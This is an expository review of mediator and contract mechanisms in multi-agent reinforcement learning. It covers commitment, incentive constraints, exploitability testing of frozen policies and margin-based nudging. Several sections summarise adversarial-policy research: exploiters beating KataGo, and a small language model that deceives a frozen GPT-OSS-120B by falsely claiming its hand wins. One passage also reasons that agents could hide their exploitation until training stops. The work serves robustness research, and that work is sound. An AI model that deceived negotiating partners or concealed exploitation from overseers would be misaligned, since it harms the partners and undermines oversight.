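With a commitment window of *k* = 1, agents decide at every step whether to join, so the mediator has to make joining worthwhile at every step. If the window is longer, joining only has to be worthwhile on average over the window. Ivanov and colleagues use the economics terms ex-post for a window of a single step, interim for several steps and ex-ante for the whole game.

A two-step prisoner's dilemma shows the difference between letting agents commit at each step and having one commitment cover both steps. The payoffs are the usual ones, except that mutual cooperation in the first step gives the first agent −1 and the second agent 4. In the second step, it gives each agent the usual 2. A naive mediator cooperates for both agents in both steps. When the agents could decide at each step, the first agent committed in the first step only 1.3% of the time, because staying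 out gave it 0 instead of −1. When a commitment covered both steps, cooperation gave the first agent a total of −1 + 2 = 1, and it committed 99% of the time.

With a long window, an agent treats committing as one action that earns the discounted sum of the next *k* rewards, and it does not learn from the moves the mediator makes for it during those steps. Its only recourse is to leave, and it cannot do so for *k* steps, so the mediator can impose losses on it during the window, as it does on the first agent in this example.

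The larger test is a public good game of ten turns. Each agent starts with one unit. On each turn it may contribute half of what it has, and the proceeds carry over to the next. The multiplier is 2 for three agents and 5 for ten.

| Reward | 3 agents, k = 1 | 3 agents, k = 10 | 10 agents, k = 1 | 10 agents, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mediator | 0.019 | 0.017 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Naive mediator | 0.145 | 0.963 | 0.0 | 0.788 |
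| Constrained mediator | 0.478 | 0.986 | 0.729 | 0.787 |

Compounding explains why the naive mediator's reward with three agents and *k* = 1 is so low, even though the agents committed two-thirds of the time, as they did in the one-step game. If all three contribute every turn, their holdings grow by half each time and end at about 57.7 units each. If one agent never contributes, it ends with about 15.7 units, which is more than the other two agents' 4.7 or so each but far less than it would have had under full cooperation.

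The same figures may explain why a window of ten turns works so well without any constraints. An agent that must choose once for the whole game earns 57.7 units inside the coalition, but only 15.7 if it stays outside and keeps its money throughout. An outsider could earn more, about 64 units, by contributing on its own for nine turns and keeping everything on the tenth, if the mediator kept contributing for the other two agents. The trained agents committed 99% of the time, so they evidently did not find this strategy.

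With three agents and *k* = 1, the constraints helped, but the agents still earned less than half of the possible reward. Ivanov and colleagues suggest two possible causes, the constant multipliers or a basic limit on what a mediator can achieve when agents reconsider at every step. Their experiments don't separate the two. With ten agents, the constraints raised the reward from zero to 0.729 when *k* was 1 but made no difference to it when *k* was 10, so in these games a long commitment makes the constraints much less necessary. Even with *k* = 10, commitment was incomplete, at 85% with the naive mediator and 91% with the constrained one.

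### Compensating the sacrificed agent

The incentive-compatibility constraint matters most when agents differ. In the prisoner's dilemma with a "sacrifice" action, the naive mediator gives the first agent 5 and the second 0, so the second agent stays out, where it can get 1. The constraint requires the mediator to give the second agent at least 1.

Mutual cooperation gives each agent 2, so the mediator could cooperate for both, for a total of 4. It can raise the total by playing mutual cooperation with probability *q* and the sacrifice otherwise. The second agent then gets 2*q* on average, which is at least 1 when *q* is at least 1/2. The total is 4*q* + 5(1 − *q*), which falls as *q* rises, so the best mixture is *q* = 1/2. This gives the first agent 3.5 and the second 1 on average, for a total of 4.5.

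The trained mediator played mutual cooperation 60.1% of the time and the sacrifice 39.8%. Both agents committed more than 98% of the time, and total welfare was about 4.35. For this game, Ivanov and colleagues had the mediator choose both moves jointly, and they capped the multipliers so that the constraint could neither vanish nor dominate the main objective.

The shortfall from 4.5 is useful because, under the learned mixture, the second agent gets about 1.2 by committing, 0.2 more than by refusing. At the theoretical optimum it would be indifferent, and a small policy error could drive it away. The constraint only stops the mediator from leaving any agent worse off than it would be outside, so the division is still unfair, with the first agent getting about 3.2.

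### The limits of the evidence

Ivanov and colleagues chose games in which the best outcome for the group is obvious, so that any failure would come from incentives. For the same reason, they did not compare their mediator with other methods. They left harder environments, where good moves are difficult to find, for later work. Their networks are tiny by current standards, with two layers of 8 to 32 units.

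The constraints also cover only one agent leaving at a time. Monderer and Tennenholtz's original theory covered groups that leave together, but the number of possible groups grows exponentially with the number of agents, and Ivanov and colleagues do not address group departures. They also assume that agents are myopically rational, meaning that each agent learns to do more of whatever increases its reward. An agent that refuses a good offer now to get a better one later violates that assumption.

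A later test raises a doubt about the training procedure. In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) ran the released code on a prisoner's dilemma with different payoffs: −1 each for mutual cooperation, −2 each for mutual defection, and, when only one defects, 0 for the defector and −3 for the cooperator. Their own method did best, followed by the naive mediator. The constrained mediator did worse than both and settled on neither cooperation nor defection. The researchers suggest that its value estimates were inaccurate and that the changing multipliers kept shifting its objective.

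This failure is surprising because the constraints should be harmless in that game. Cooperating only when both agents commit satisfies both constraints, so the multipliers should shrink until they hardly matter. Ivanov and colleagues report only the naive mediator for the plain dilemma, so the two papers do not contradict each other. Zhu and colleagues were also promoting a rival method, and tuning the older one might have fixed the problem. Still, the changing weights that hold the public good mediator near 0.75 could plausibly cause instability in other games.

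### Commitment without a mediator

Zhu and colleagues propose a method without a third party that chooses moves. At each step, every agent announces the action it proposes to take. All agents then see the full set of proposals, and each accepts or rejects it. If everyone accepts, the agents must carry out their proposals, and if anyone rejects, each acts independently. Something still has to enforce the agreement, but it needs no policy of its own, so there is no learned mediator that could have errors.

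During training, each agent in this scheme computes how a small change in its proposal policy would change the others' decisions about whether to accept, and through them its own return. It can use the others' actual policies or estimates of them, and agents learned to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma either way. An optional constraint penalises joint proposals that would leave any agent worse off than independent action. Zhu and colleagues report that the agents also learned to cooperate in a 16-step game on a small grid, where the mediators and the other methods they tested failed to reach cooperation.

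Longer commitments helped here too. In one game, each agent gets 0 if both choose the same action, while different actions give 2 to one agent and −1 to the other. No agreement about a single step benefits both. When the agents could commit to several steps at once, they learned to take turns getting the 2, which gives each agent a total of 1 over every two steps.

Because an agreement needs everyone's consent, no agent can stay outside it and profit from the others' cooperation. But the agreement itself can allow some agents to free ride. In Zhu and colleagues' public good games with a multiplier of 1.5, groups of two, three, five and ten agents all accepted the joint proposal more than 99% of the time. Full contribution would produce total payoffs of 1, 1.5, 2.5 and 5, respectively. The reported totals are 0.997, 1.491, 1.989 and 3.659.

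The first two are essentially full cooperation. The total for five agents matches what four contributors would produce, and the total for ten matches seven or eight. These are close to the smallest groups in which contributing is still profitable, four out of five and seven out of ten. Some agents probably propose to keep their money, and the rest accept because a plan with a few free riders is still better for them than no plan. Such a plan also satisfies the optional constraint, since it leaves nobody worse off than acting independently would. That constraint resembles incentive compatibility, but the scheme has no equivalent of the encouragement constraint.

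Unanimity also changes what a hostile agent can do. Zhu and colleagues point out that their agents reject a proposal in which the other side defects, and then defect themselves, so a malicious partner cannot exploit their cooperation. But in a larger group, one agent that always refuses cancels the agreement for everyone. A mediator that acts for those who have joined can keep some cooperation going without the agent that refuses.

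### Mediators that choose a leader

In *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Dodwadmath and Maghsudi, 2025), the mediator has the much narrower job of deciding which agent leads. The leader moves first at each step and the others respond, which gives the leader an advantage. The mediator's objective is fairness, which in the experiments means maximizing the worst-off agent's return.

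Their version of the prisoner's dilemma lasts four steps. At each step, if the leader cooperates, it gets 2 and its follower gets 1. If the leader defects, it gets 3 and its follower gets −2. Two agents who take turns leading each end with 2 if they always defect and 6 if they always cooperate. Since the leader gains 1 at each step by defecting, the mediator needs a way to make defecting lead to a later loss.

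The mediator records the rewards each agent has collected and uses this record to choose the next leader. An agent that takes too much can lose its turn. This threat doesn't work at the last step, because no turns remain. Dodwadmath and Maghsudi therefore let the mediator threaten to move rewards between agents after the final step, by up to the largest gap between any two agents' rewards in that step. If the last leader behaves well, the mediator transfers nothing.

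In five training runs per game, the full method produced fairer results than fixed leaders, alternating leaders or leaders chosen by vote. It reached the best possible level in a version of chicken with two and with four agents, and came close in the prisoner's dilemma. Without the threat of a final transfer, some leaders defected at the end. When the record of past rewards was also removed, leaders switched between fair and selfish actions and the results varied widely.

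A second set of experiments showed when the incentives matter. A leader chose which resource the group would collect, and each choice gave either 5 to the leader and 1 to the follower, or 4 to each. When only one of the two agents had a selfish option, the mediator could get a fair result by always choosing the other as leader. When both had one, only the full method consistently led the leader to choose the equal split.

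Agents in this design have no "commit" action and cannot opt out, so the mediator does not have to persuade them to join. Through the final transfer, it can also take rewards from an agent that never agreed to the arrangement, which Ivanov and colleagues' mediator cannot do. Dodwadmath and Maghsudi prove that leaders converge to fair behaviour when everyone knows the rules of the game, leading is always an advantage, and each agent has exactly one action in each state that maximises its chances of leading again. They also assume that followers maximise their immediate reward in a way everyone can predict, which rules out a follower that deliberately responds badly to influence who leads next.

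## Whether exploiting agents correct the mediator

When two of three agents had committed to the constrained mediator in the public good game, it contributed for each of them with probability 0.774, close to the derived limit of 0.75. Ivanov and colleagues call this precision especially surprising. They attribute it to the agents, whose attempts to exploit the mediator immediately corrected its policy whenever it drifted from the right value. If this holds in general, a mediator trained with agents that exploit it should finish training with few exploitable errors.

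The argument depends on several conditions holding together. Training must include agents that would exploit the mediator, and these agents must find its errors while it is still learning. The mediator's updates must then reduce those errors rather than make its policy cycle. The agents must also respond only to what they can gain now, without considering how the mediator will change.

### How the correction works

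Suppose the mediator contributes too often for a pair, say with probability 0.85. The third agent then gets about 1.13 by staying out and 1 by joining, so it learns to stay out more. Each absence gives the mediator's critic an example of what an outsider gets and triggers an update of the weight ν, which training adjusts only for agents outside the coalition. Because the agent gets more by staying out than by joining, ν rises, and the mediator learns to contribute less for pairs.

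Agents correct only the errors they can profit from, and no agent can profit when the mediator contributes too rarely. The mediator's own objective corrects that error instead, because it favours contributing for the pair again once ν has fallen.

An agent that stays out by accident gives the mediator the same example, and triggers the same update, as one that stays out to exploit it. In a one-move game, accidental absences are enough to correct the mediator, because an outsider can do no better than keep its unit. Genuine exploiters matter most in longer games, where the critic estimates what an outsider earns under its current policy and so misses any profitable plan that no agent has tried.

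### Where the argument can break

Ivanov and colleagues ensured that would-be exploiters were present by having each agent learn only from its own reward. But exploiters become rarer as the mediator succeeds. At the reported commitment rate of 0.916, exactly one of the three agents does not commit in about 21% of rounds, and at a rate of 0.99 that would fall to 3%. In a game with many states, these rounds must also include the states where the mediator errs if exploitation is to correct it.

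Whether agents find the mediator's errors depends on the game. In the one-move game they choose among three actions, so a large error is hard to miss. Errors are easier to miss in the ten-turn version with a single commitment. There, the trained agents evidently did not find the plan of contributing independently for nine turns and keeping everything on the tenth, which would have earned more reward than committing if the mediator had kept contributing for the others.

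The mediator keeps learning only as long as its designer lets it. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, point out that developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it, so that retraining cannot introduce new faults. A designer who freezes a mediator also prevents exploiting agents from correcting it.

Even while training continues, the updates need not shrink the error. A simplified model of the three-agent game, which is not in the paper, shows why. Suppose that the critic is exact, the updates are small, two agents always commit and the third is absent often enough to keep ν moving. Let *p* be the probability that the mediator contributes for a pair. Then

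- *p* rises when ν is below 1/2 and falls when ν is above 1/2;
- ν rises when *p* is above 3/4 and falls when *p* is below 3/4.

If *p* starts above 3/4 and the weight ν starts at 1/2, ν rises and *p* begins to fall. When *p* is back at 3/4, ν is well above 1/2, so *p* keeps falling. ν then starts to fall too, and when it reaches 1/2 again, *p* is far below 3/4. The two quantities circle the point they are supposed to reach, much as predator and prey populations do in the standard model. Over a full circle, *p* averages exactly 3/4, because log ν ends where it began and changes at a rate proportional to 4*p*/3 − 1.

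The published 0.774 is an average over ten training runs, so it is consistent both with ten mediators that all settled near 0.75 and with ten that were stopped at different points of such a circle. Freezing a mediator fixes its policy at whatever point it has reached. Real training also has noise, imperfect critics and agents whose commitment varies, any of which could damp the circling or make it worse. But *ApproxED* reports that earlier methods for finding equilibria usually cycle or diverge, and the constrained mediator that failed to settle in Zhu and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma may be another case.

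Finally, the argument assumes myopic agents. An agent that expects the mediator to be frozen after training has a reason to wait, because the mediator learns to correct an error that is exploited during training. If the agent commits until training stops, it can then exploit the error for as long as the mediator is in use.

### The published mediator, frozen

Ivanov and colleagues trained the mediator and the agents together throughout. The calculation below, which is not theirs, uses their published probabilities to work out what agents could gain if the mediator stopped learning. It treats the averages over ten runs as the policy of a single mediator and assumes that this mediator never contributes for an agent that commits alone.

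If two agents commit and the third stays out, expected contributions total 2 × 0.774 = 1.548, and the third agent receives (2/3) × 1.548 = 1.032. If the third agent joins, the mediator contributes for each of the three with probability 0.996, and that agent's expected payoff is 2 × 0.996 − 0.996 = 0.996. The other cases follow in the same way.

| Other agents committed | Payoff from committing | Payoff from staying out |
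|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.996 | 1.032 |
| 1 | 0.258 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the other two agents always commit, an agent gains 0.036 by staying out. This gain is the mediator's exploitability for each agent, so universal commitment is not quite an equilibrium. If only one other agent commits, an agent gains 0.258 by joining, because the mediator contributes for a pair but not for a single agent.

These two incentives balance if every agent commits with some probability *q*. Both of the others then commit with probability *q*², and exactly one does with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*). Committing and staying out are equally good when

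0.036 *q*² = 0.258 × 2*q*(1 − *q*)

which gives *q* = 0.516/0.552, or about 0.93. The reported commitment rate is 0.916. The agreement is suggestive, though some of the shortfall from 1 may have a duller cause. In the prisoner's dilemma, where committing was clearly the best response to a committed partner, the trained agents still committed only 96 to 97% of the time.

The same balance may explain why training left the error in place. The encouragement constraint compares joining with staying out on average, across whatever coalitions the other agents form. If the others always commit, the constraint limits the probability to 0.75. If they commit 91.6% of the time, an agent that stays out risks leaving only one committed agent, for which the mediator contributes nothing, and the limit rises to about 0.78. The mediator's probability of 0.774 already satisfies this limit, so correction stops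 while the agents still stay out often enough to keep the limit above 0.75.

With a frozen mediator, this balance is unstable. If one agent commits slightly less often than the other two, the others gain by committing more, since a pair depends on both its members. Once they do, the first agent gains by committing even less. Agents that keep learning should therefore reach a point where two always commit and one never does. The naive mediator allows a partial test of this prediction, because it hardly reacts to what outsiders earn. If all three agents had committed independently at the reported average rate of 0.658, its learned policy would have produced a reward of about 0.58. With one permanent free rider, it would have produced 0.66. The reported reward is 0.652, which is much closer to the free-rider case.

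If one of three committed agents left, the group's average total payoff, which equals the average number of contributions, would fall from 2.988 to 1.548. The agent that left would gain 0.036, and the two that stayed would lose 0.738 each. This loss would result from an error of 0.024 in one probability. Under a perfect mediator, the total would also fall by half if one left, since that is how the mediator deters free riding, but no agent would have a reason to leave.

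An agent might take a while to notice the gain. Its reward from staying out has a standard deviation of about 0.39 per round, eleven times the gain, so it needs several hundred rounds to tell the two options apart reliably. This casts doubt on the idea that agents correct the mediator at once when the remaining error is small. After deployment, this delay offers little protection because the agents may have as many rounds as they need.

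In the prisoner's dilemma with a "sacrifice" action, by contrast, the second agent has no reason to leave the mediator. The trained mediator chose mutual cooperation about 60% of the time, where the best mixture was 50%. That error is four times the one in the public good game, but it makes commitment more attractive, as an extra payment to the agent would. The second agent gets 1.2 by committing and 1 by staying out, so freezing this mediator would be safe against it.

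### What fresh exploiters find in other frozen policies

Researchers have tested frozen policies most thoroughly in two-player zero-sum games, often with policies that had already trained against opponents trying to beat them. Gleave and colleagues took simulated robots that other researchers had trained in pairs for between 680 million and 1.36 billion time steps. They froze one robot's policy and trained a new opponent against it for 20 million steps. In one game, a runner wins by getting past a blocker. The runner's normal opponent won 47% of the time, and the new one won 86% of the time. The new blocker never stood up. It lay on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over.

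The new opponent was exploiting what the runner saw. When Gleave and colleagues hid the opponent's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of the games against it. The runner's training partners had learned for far longer than the new opponent without exposing this weakness, so years of simulated competition had not corrected it. Training the runner further against the new opponent cut that opponent's success rate from 87% to about 10%. A second opponent, trained in the same way against the retrained runner, won at least as often as the first had, but by a different method, lying down where the runner would trip over it.

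The robots were not very good at their games, which could explain these results. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, therefore attacked KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human player. KataGo had learned mainly by playing against itself, which should have removed the exploits that are easy to find. The first attack tricked it into passing too early, and a simple rule against early passes stopped that. They then trained a second attacker against the repaired program, and it lured KataGo into losing a large ring-shaped group of stones. This attacker won more than 97% of games against a superhuman version of KataGo, though amateur players could beat it easily, and its training took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

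*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) later tested correction by exploiters directly, alternating for nine rounds between training an attacker against KataGo and training KataGo to resist it. This met most of the conditions in the self-correction argument, because determined exploiters found real errors and the victim was still learning. In each round, KataGo learned to beat the latest attacker in most games. Yet the last attacker won 42% of its games against the final KataGo when KataGo examined 65,536 positions before each move. Almost all the attacks were variations on the ring. People could see that they were the same trick, but KataGo's defence against one version did not carry over to the next.

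The nine rounds did make attacks harder. Tseng and colleagues also used less than 5% of the computation spent on the final KataGo to train a new attacker that had never played the intermediate versions. It won 81% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% at 4,096. Two other defences also failed. One added hand-made examples of the ring to KataGo's training, and the other gave a Go program a different kind of neural network. Defending against any fixed attack took little computation, but finding new attacks took 18 times as much as learning to resist them. If mediators are similar, most of the computation needed to correct one will go into producing good exploiters.

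Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a wider range of opponents, possibly with PSRO, which keeps adding best responses to a pool of strategies. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested policies trained with PSRO and with league training, which also uses a population of opponents, in another two-player game. These policies were generally harder to exploit than a policy trained alone, but a newly trained exploiter eventually won more than half its games against each of them. Tseng and colleagues also suggest continuing to update the victim while attackers are learning. For a mediator, this would let exploitation correct it again, but would also let agents manipulate what it learns.

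Defense may be harder in games with several agents. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested an existing defense, retraining victims against attackers. It worked when one attacker faced one victim in a zero-sum game and the defender knew the attacker in advance. A mediator usually faces several agents in a game where all of them can gain, and its designer may not know who they will be.

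### Frozen language models

The closest evidence from a game with room for cooperation comes from *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025), in which two language models repeatedly divide ten coins. In each round, each model privately receives rock, paper or scissors. The model with the winning hand values every coin at 10, and the other values every coin at 1. They exchange messages and then simultaneously propose how many coins to take. If they ask for more than ten in total, the game scales both requests down. The models average 50 each per round if they tell the truth and give all the coins to whoever values them more, but 27.5 if both always ask for everything.

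Piche and colleagues froze GPT-OSS-120B, an openly available OpenAI model, with its reasoning effort set to low. They then trained a much smaller 7-billion-parameter model to maximise its own reward when playing against GPT-OSS-120B. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to exploit the large one. Sometimes it claimed that scissors beat rock, which made its hand appear to be the winning one, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted the claim and asked for fewer coins. A single run against GPT-5 nano, a small commercial model from OpenAI, gave a similar result after about 150 steps.

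The same kind of exploiter failed against another group of frozen 7-billion-parameter models, which Piche and colleagues had trained with a method called Advantage Alignment. The method adds a term to ordinary reinforcement learning that favours actions that help the other player after the agent has been doing well, and actions that hurt the other player after the agent has been doing badly. These models mostly cooperated, retaliated when the other side became greedy, and cooperated again once the other side did. The exploiter learned to cooperate with them because it found nothing that earned more.

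The protection was incomplete, since greedy opponents averaged 30.0 against the reciprocating models, slightly more than the 27.5 they average against each other. The reciprocating models averaged 26.2 in those games. But two reciprocating models averaged 41.6 each when they played each other, so an opponent that could learn would do much better by cooperating. Two of the eight training runs settled on greedy play. Piche and colleagues claim robustness only against the opponents they tried and give no worst-case guarantee.

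Another of their experiments bears on whether the presence of exploiters is enough to correct the mediator. They still trained the model against a store of its earlier versions but removed the Advantage Alignment term, and every run ended in greedy play. Varied opponents did not teach the models to reciprocate without an objective that rewarded it. Similarly, the naive mediator trained alongside self-interested agents and never learned to deter the free rider.

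None of the targets in these studies was a mediator. In the robot games and in Go, every blunder by the victim helps its opponent, whereas many of a mediator's errors benefit nobody. Gleave and colleagues chose zero-sum games partly because even the best policy may be exploitable in collaborative activities such as driving. An agent facing a mediator in a one-move game has very little to search through, but in a long game an outsider acts at every step and can steer play towards states that were rare in the mediator's training, much as the Go attackers did. The reciprocating language models most resemble a mediator that withholds cooperation from outsiders, and their results suggest that a frozen policy can resist exploitation if exploiting it reduces the exploiter's own reward enough.

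### Testing a frozen mediator

These results suggest a test that a designer can run before deploying a mediator. The designer stops the mediator's training, has every agent but one commit, and trains the remaining agent from scratch to maximise its own return. This is an ordinary single-agent problem because nothing else in the game is learning. The designer then compares the agent's return with what it would get by committing. The designer repeats the search for each agent, with different random starts and training methods, and reports the largest gain found and how much training it took. Picking the highest of many noisy results exaggerates the gain, so the designer should measure the best exploiter again on new rounds of play.

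The exploiters should be new because the agents from joint training have already adapted to the mediator. A mediator and its training partners can reach a local equilibrium, in which an agent gains nothing from a small change to its policy but would gain from a large one. Gleave and colleagues expect fresh attackers to succeed even then, since they start from a random policy that is probably far from the one the partners settled on. Wang and colleagues let their attackers query the victim's network to predict its moves, but not inspect its weights. A designer can give exploiters the same access to the mediator.

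Testing a single exploiter may understate the damage once everyone adapts. In the public good calculation, the first agent to leave gains only 0.036, but the group's total payoff falls by almost half. A second experiment should therefore let all the agents learn at the same time against the frozen mediator and record how the total changes.

The exploiters in this test seek their own gain, so the test will not find sabotage. An attacker trained only to lower the others' payoffs would find it, but might behave in ways that no self-interested agent would. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) offers a compromise. Its attacker looks for the policy that most hurts a fixed victim, but only among policies that are a best response to some possible behaviour of the other player, which excludes policies that do damage for its own sake.

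The largest gain any exploiter finds is only a lower bound on exploitability, because a strategy that no exploiter tried might earn more. A poor search can therefore make a system look more robust than it is. In three of the nine rounds that Tseng and colleagues ran, the attacker did badly against the KataGo version it had trained to beat, but the attacker from the last round beat all of those versions.

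Different searches also miss different ways to exploit a player. In a simplified version of Texas Hold'em, Timbers and colleagues compared their learned exploiter with an older search that relies on hand-written poker rules. Against a player that always calls, the learned exploiter found 69% of the true exploitability and the older search found 99%. Against a player that acts at random, the figures were 99% and 65%. Running both and keeping the higher figure gives a better lower bound, but an upper bound requires a proof or a check of every strategy. Such a check is easy for three agents and one move but soon becomes impossible in longer games.

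## Small errors and safety margins

In the public good game, even a perfect mediator leaves the agent indifferent between staying and leaving, so an error of 0.024 in one probability made leaving profitable. A designer can protect against such errors by adding a margin, so that the intended behaviour beats the agent's best alternative by more than the error. Some margins lower payoffs in every round, while others don't lower them as long as everyone behaves as intended.

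### A contract with no slack

The problem is easiest to see when the mediator pays the agent. Contract theory calls such a mediator a principal. The principal cannot observe the agent's actions, only their outcomes, so it promises a non-negative payment for each possible outcome.

*Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues, 2024) uses an example in which an agent can make an effort at a cost of 0.8 or do nothing for free. The agent succeeds 90% of the time with effort and 10% of the time without it. Success is worth 14/9, or about 1.56, to the principal. If the principal pays *b* for success, the agent's expected payoff is 0.9*b* − 0.8 with effort and 0.1*b* without it. The two are equal at *b* = 1. The other rows below follow from the same figures.

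| Payment for success | Agent's payoff from effort | Agent's payoff from idleness | Principal's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.800 | 0 | 0.156 |
| 0.99 | 0.091 | 0.099 | 0.057 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.500 |
| 1.01 | 0.109 | 0.101 | 0.491 |
| 1.05 | 0.145 | 0.105 | 0.455 |

The optimal payment is exactly 1, on the usual assumption that an indifferent agent does what the principal prefers. Paying 0.01 too much costs the principal 0.009, while paying 0.01 too little costs it 0.443 because the agent stops making an effort. The principal is then worse off than if it had offered nothing, since it still pays whenever the idle agent gets lucky.

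Any payment beyond the point where the agent is indifferent is wasted if the principal's estimates are perfect, so optimising the contract removes any safety margin.

Mediators that only supply information can be just as fragile. Camara, Hartline and Johnsen (2020), in *Mechanisms for a No-Regret Agent*, describe a drug company that designs a clinical trial to persuade a regulator. A third of drugs are good, and the regulator approves a drug if it is at least as likely to be good as bad. The company's best trial recommends approval for every good drug and half of the bad ones. A recommended drug is then exactly as likely to be good as bad, so the regulator approves two-thirds of all drugs.

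Now suppose only 33% of drugs are good. A recommended drug is then slightly more likely to be bad than good, so the regulator rejects them all. If the trial recommended 45% of the bad drugs instead of half, the approval rate would start at about 63% instead of 67%, but the regulator would keep following the trial's recommendations until the share of good drugs fell below 31%.

### Learning contracts over many steps

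Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues extend the contract problem to Markov games. At each step the principal sees the state and offers a contract, the agent sees the contract and acts, and the outcome determines the next state. They look for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the agent always plays a best response and the principal offers the best contract in every state, even states that rarely occur.

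A principal could sometimes earn more by threatening to offer bad contracts in certain states. Suppose the effort problem above arises twice, and success or failure in the first step determines which of two identical states comes next. In the subgame-perfect equilibrium, the principal pays 1 for each success and expects to earn 1 in total. If it threatened to pay nothing in the second step after a failure in the first, it could offer 0.9 for success in the first step and expect to earn a little over 1.04. But effort fails 10% of the time, and both sides would then lose a profitable second contract if the principal carried out the threat. Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues prefer the subgame-perfect solution partly for this reason, since agents that are still learning make many mistakes.

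Their method alternates between the two sides. It starts with a principal that never pays and repeats two steps:

1. Find the agent's best response to every contract it might face now, assuming that the principal keeps to its current policy later.
2. Find the principal's best policy against an agent that responds in this way.

After the first round, the contracts for the last step of the game are correct. The agent then has a correct view of the future at the step before it, so the next round corrects the contracts for that step too. In a game with horizon *T*, the procedure reaches equilibrium after at most *T* + 1 rounds.

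In a game without a last step, the principal's payments may never settle. Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues give an example with two states, in which the principal calculates that a payment of 1.25 will induce effort in the first state. The promise of future payments makes that state more attractive to the agent, but effort tends to move the game out of it, so the agent now requires 1.652. Success is worth only 1.5 to the principal, so it goes back to paying nothing, and the cycle starts again.

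Within each round, the principal has to find the cheapest contract that makes a recommended action *a\** worthwhile. This is a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly:

minimise E[b | a\*], subject to E[b | a\*] + Q(a\*) ≥ E[b | a] + Q(a) for every other action a

Here E[b | a] is the expected payment after action *a*, and Q(a) is everything else the agent can expect from that action, including its cost and all future rewards and payments. In the one-step example, Q is −0.8 for effort and 0 for idleness, and the solution is the payment of 1. In the cheapest contract that pays anything, at least one constraint holds with equality, so the agent is indifferent between the recommended action and some other action.

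In a large game, one neural network has to estimate the agent's Q, and another how much the principal can earn by inducing each action. The linear program needs Q, so during training the principal has access to the agent's own estimates. Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues then test the trained principal on an agent whose estimates it cannot see. In their strictest test, the agent computes its exact best response. If the training estimate of Q was slightly wrong, this agent may reject contracts that looked sufficient in training.

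### Nudging and what it costs

Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues propose a remedy called nudging, which adds a margin ξ to the right-hand side of each constraint, so the agent must prefer the recommended action by at least ξ. If the estimates of Q are wrong by at most *E*, the program may overestimate the value of the recommended action by *E* and underestimate that of the best alternative by *E*. A margin of 2*E* covers both errors, so the agent complies even in the worst case.

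Their Proposition 4.1 gives the price of this protection. With suitable nudges, the principal's payoff is at least

u\* − 2D₀ − 2 Σₜ γᵗEₜ / d_min

The terms have the following meanings:

- u\* is the principal's payoff in the exact equilibrium.
- D₀ is the error in the principal's own value estimates, added up over the game with later steps discounted. It counts twice because the principal may overrate a poor recommendation by D₀ and underrate the best one by as much.
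- Eₜ is the error in the agent's estimated values at step *t*, including errors carried back from later steps. The nudge at that step has to be 2Eₜ, and γᵗ discounts it.
- d_min measures how well outcomes reveal actions. For each recommended action, take the outcome that most sets it apart and compare its probability under that action and under a rival. The smallest such difference in the whole game is d_min.

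The last term matters because an agent that disobeys may also collect part of the nudge. In the one-step example, the probability of success is 0.9 with effort and 0.1 without, so d_min is 0.8. If each value estimate may be wrong by 0.02, the margin has to be 0.04. The payment for success then rises to 1.05, which costs the principal 0.045, just under the formula's limit of 0.05. If the probability of success were 0.55 with effort and 0.45 without, the same margin would cost 0.22. When the principal can see the actions themselves, a nudge costs only its face value.

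The proof assumes that, for every action, some outcome is more likely under that action than under any other. Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues state that this always holds if there are at least as many outcomes as actions, but it can fail even then. Suppose one action produces an even mixture of the outcomes of two others. Its expected payment is always the average of theirs, so nudging cannot protect it, because no contract can make it more attractive relative to both.

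The guarantee also weakens quickly as games get longer. Suppose learning adds an error of ε at every step and rewards are not discounted. The last step then needs a margin of 2ε, the one before it 4ε, and so on back to the start. Over *n* steps the margins add up to n(n + 1)ε, which is 110ε for ten steps and 2,550ε for fifty. Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues say their bounds are loose, so the margins actually needed may be much smaller.

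Choosing the nudge also poses a more practical difficulty, because the designer has to know Eₜ. Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues suggest taking it from known convergence rates for this kind of learning, but the classical rate they cite applies to a table of values, not to a neural network. The guarantee is lost if the designer's guess is too low, and a guess that is too high means overpaying at every step.

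Camara and colleagues treat the size of the margin as a choice. They study a principal and an agent that interact repeatedly, and prove a bound on the principal's loss. Ignoring constants, the bound is *m* + *e*/*m*, where *m* is the margin and *e* combines the agent's failures to respond optimally with the principal's errors in forecasting and approximation. A wider margin adds to the loss directly but reduces the effect of errors. The bound is smallest when *m* = √*e*, where it equals 2√*e*. If *e* is 0.01, the best margin is 0.1 and the bound is 0.2. Reducing *e* by a factor of 100 reduces the bound by only a factor of 10.

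### Experiments with and without nudging

Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues first tested their method without nudging, on games small enough to solve exactly. Each game was a tree of ten successive decisions with 1,023 states and random costs and benefits. The agent chose between a free action and a costly one that usually benefited the principal. In the exact solution, the principal pays for the costly action in about 60% of states.

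Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues generated three trees and trained five principals on each. Against an agent that computed its exact best response, the learned principals earned within 1 to 2% of the optimum, although they recommended the right action in only about 90% of states. The researchers infer that the wrong recommendations were mostly in states that play rarely reached or where the choice hardly mattered.

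This is better than we would expect from the one-step contract. If estimation errors were equally likely in either direction, about half of the contracts without slack would underpay. The results include the payoffs and the quality of the recommendations but not how often the exact agent disobeyed, so they don't explain why underpayment did so little harm.

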